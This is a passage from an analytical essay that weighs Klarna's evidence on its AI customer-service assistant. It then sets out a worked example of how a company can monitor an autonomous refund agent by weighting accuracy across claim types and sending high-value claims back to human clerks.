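In both February 2024 and May 2025, Klarna said its assistant did two-thirds of the work. If that is right, the assistant did not move from a selected queue to the whole one between those dates, although the mix of chats it handled may have changed. There is some support for the view that it did well on easy chats and then failed on hard ones. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle more nuanced questions.

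Klarna disputes that there was a reversal. City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO* reports the company's position that it never fully removed human support and that a pilot with two new human agents was an addition. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski's remark about quality may not have concerned the assistant's answers, since he then talked about investing in human support. Leggett said that Klarna had laid off representatives with institutional knowledge. Service could have worsened because fewer or less experienced people were handling the remaining third, while the assistant performed as well as before.

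Klarna's figures are inconclusive. In the same month as the "lower quality" remark, the company reported that satisfaction had stayed steady while service costs fell from $0.32 to $0.19 per transaction over two years, according to CX Dive (2025). In November 2025, it described satisfaction with the assistant as "on-par" with that for human agents. But a Klarna spokesperson had said that AI "solves the easy stuff", and equal ratings on easier chats would not show that the assistant was as good as people at the same work.

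Klarna's costs are also weak evidence. It spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier, but its active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that Klarna was paying to bring people back. AI wasn't clearly responsible for the earlier savings either. Fintech Takes notes that these costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, but more than half of that reduction came before Klarna launched the assistant in February 2024.

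Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) credits "AI-enabled productivity gains" with helping to contain operating costs, which is a claim about efficiency, not accuracy. On 17 November 2026, Klarna opened a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of early users (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*, 2026). If those users bring simpler requests than Klarna's other customers, the assistant's early results will also be inflated.

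To separate the causes, an outsider would need the assistant's accuracy on each type of chat before and after May 2025, graded the same way, and a count of the chats that went to people. Satisfaction averages, savings and "full-time equivalents" can't replace those records. Klarna is therefore poor evidence of how much accuracy falls after promotion, or even that it fell in this case.

### Monitoring the cases staff used to keep

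A company that promotes an agent can avoid this position by separately scoring, from the first day, the kinds of case that staff used to keep for themselves. The routing model can identify these cases, but on the refund desk claim type is enough to identify most of them, so the company can simply track ambiguous and high-value claims separately.

A plain random sample of 400 claims would include only about 40 high-value ones, so the estimate of the agent's accuracy on them could be off by 15 points in either direction. The company can instead grade 100 routine, 150 ambiguous and 150 high-value claims, then weight the accuracy on each type by that type's share of the queue.

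| Type of case | Graded | Right | Accuracy | Share of queue | Contribution to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100 | 95 | 95.0% | 70% | 66.5 points |
| Ambiguous | 150 | 93 | 62.0% | 20% | 12.4 points |
| High-value | 150 | 77 | 51.3% | 10% | 5.1 points |

The contributions add up to 84.0%. Someone who divided the 265 right answers by 400 without applying the weights would get 66% and might shut down the agent for no reason. The heavier sampling roughly halves the margin of error for high-value claims, to 8 points. The margin for overall accuracy is about 3.5 points, much the same as with a plain random sample.

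Some errors appear only later, when a customer reopens a case, disputes a charge with the bank or writes again about the same parcel. The company should track these outcomes for each group and allow the same waiting time in both periods. Customers have had little time to reopen last week's claims, so comparing those with claims from three months ago would make the autonomous agent look better than it is. Reopened cases also reveal only some kinds of mistake. A customer whose valid claim the agent refused may well complain, but one who received $2,000 on a false claim won't, so graders still have to check a sample of the payments.

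When one group does badly, the company can try restoring human routing for that group before withdrawing the agent altogether. At the accuracies in the example, the agent's errors cost about $1.07 million a month, of which high-value claims account for $980,000. Sending those claims back to people removes 91% of that cost and moves only 10% of the claims, though clerks would need about 500 hours a month to handle them at the old handling times. The company should make the routing a written rule so that it can count the claims involved. It can also have the agent draft answers to a small random sample of them, with a clerk approving each one, to find out whether the agent improves.

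Restoring one group also helps to locate the unexplained part of the fall. Without high-value claims, the pre-promotion estimate implies that the agent should be right on 90.6% of the remaining 9,000 claims, but in the example it is right on only 87.7%. The cause of this shortfall must therefore affect routine and ambiguous claims. The company should next check what changed for those claims and, if the log shows a recent software update, go back to the earlier version. If the agent also does worse on claims that clerks would always have delegated, and no such repair helps, restoring the old routing won't bring back the 95.0%, so the company should return the whole agent to supervision.
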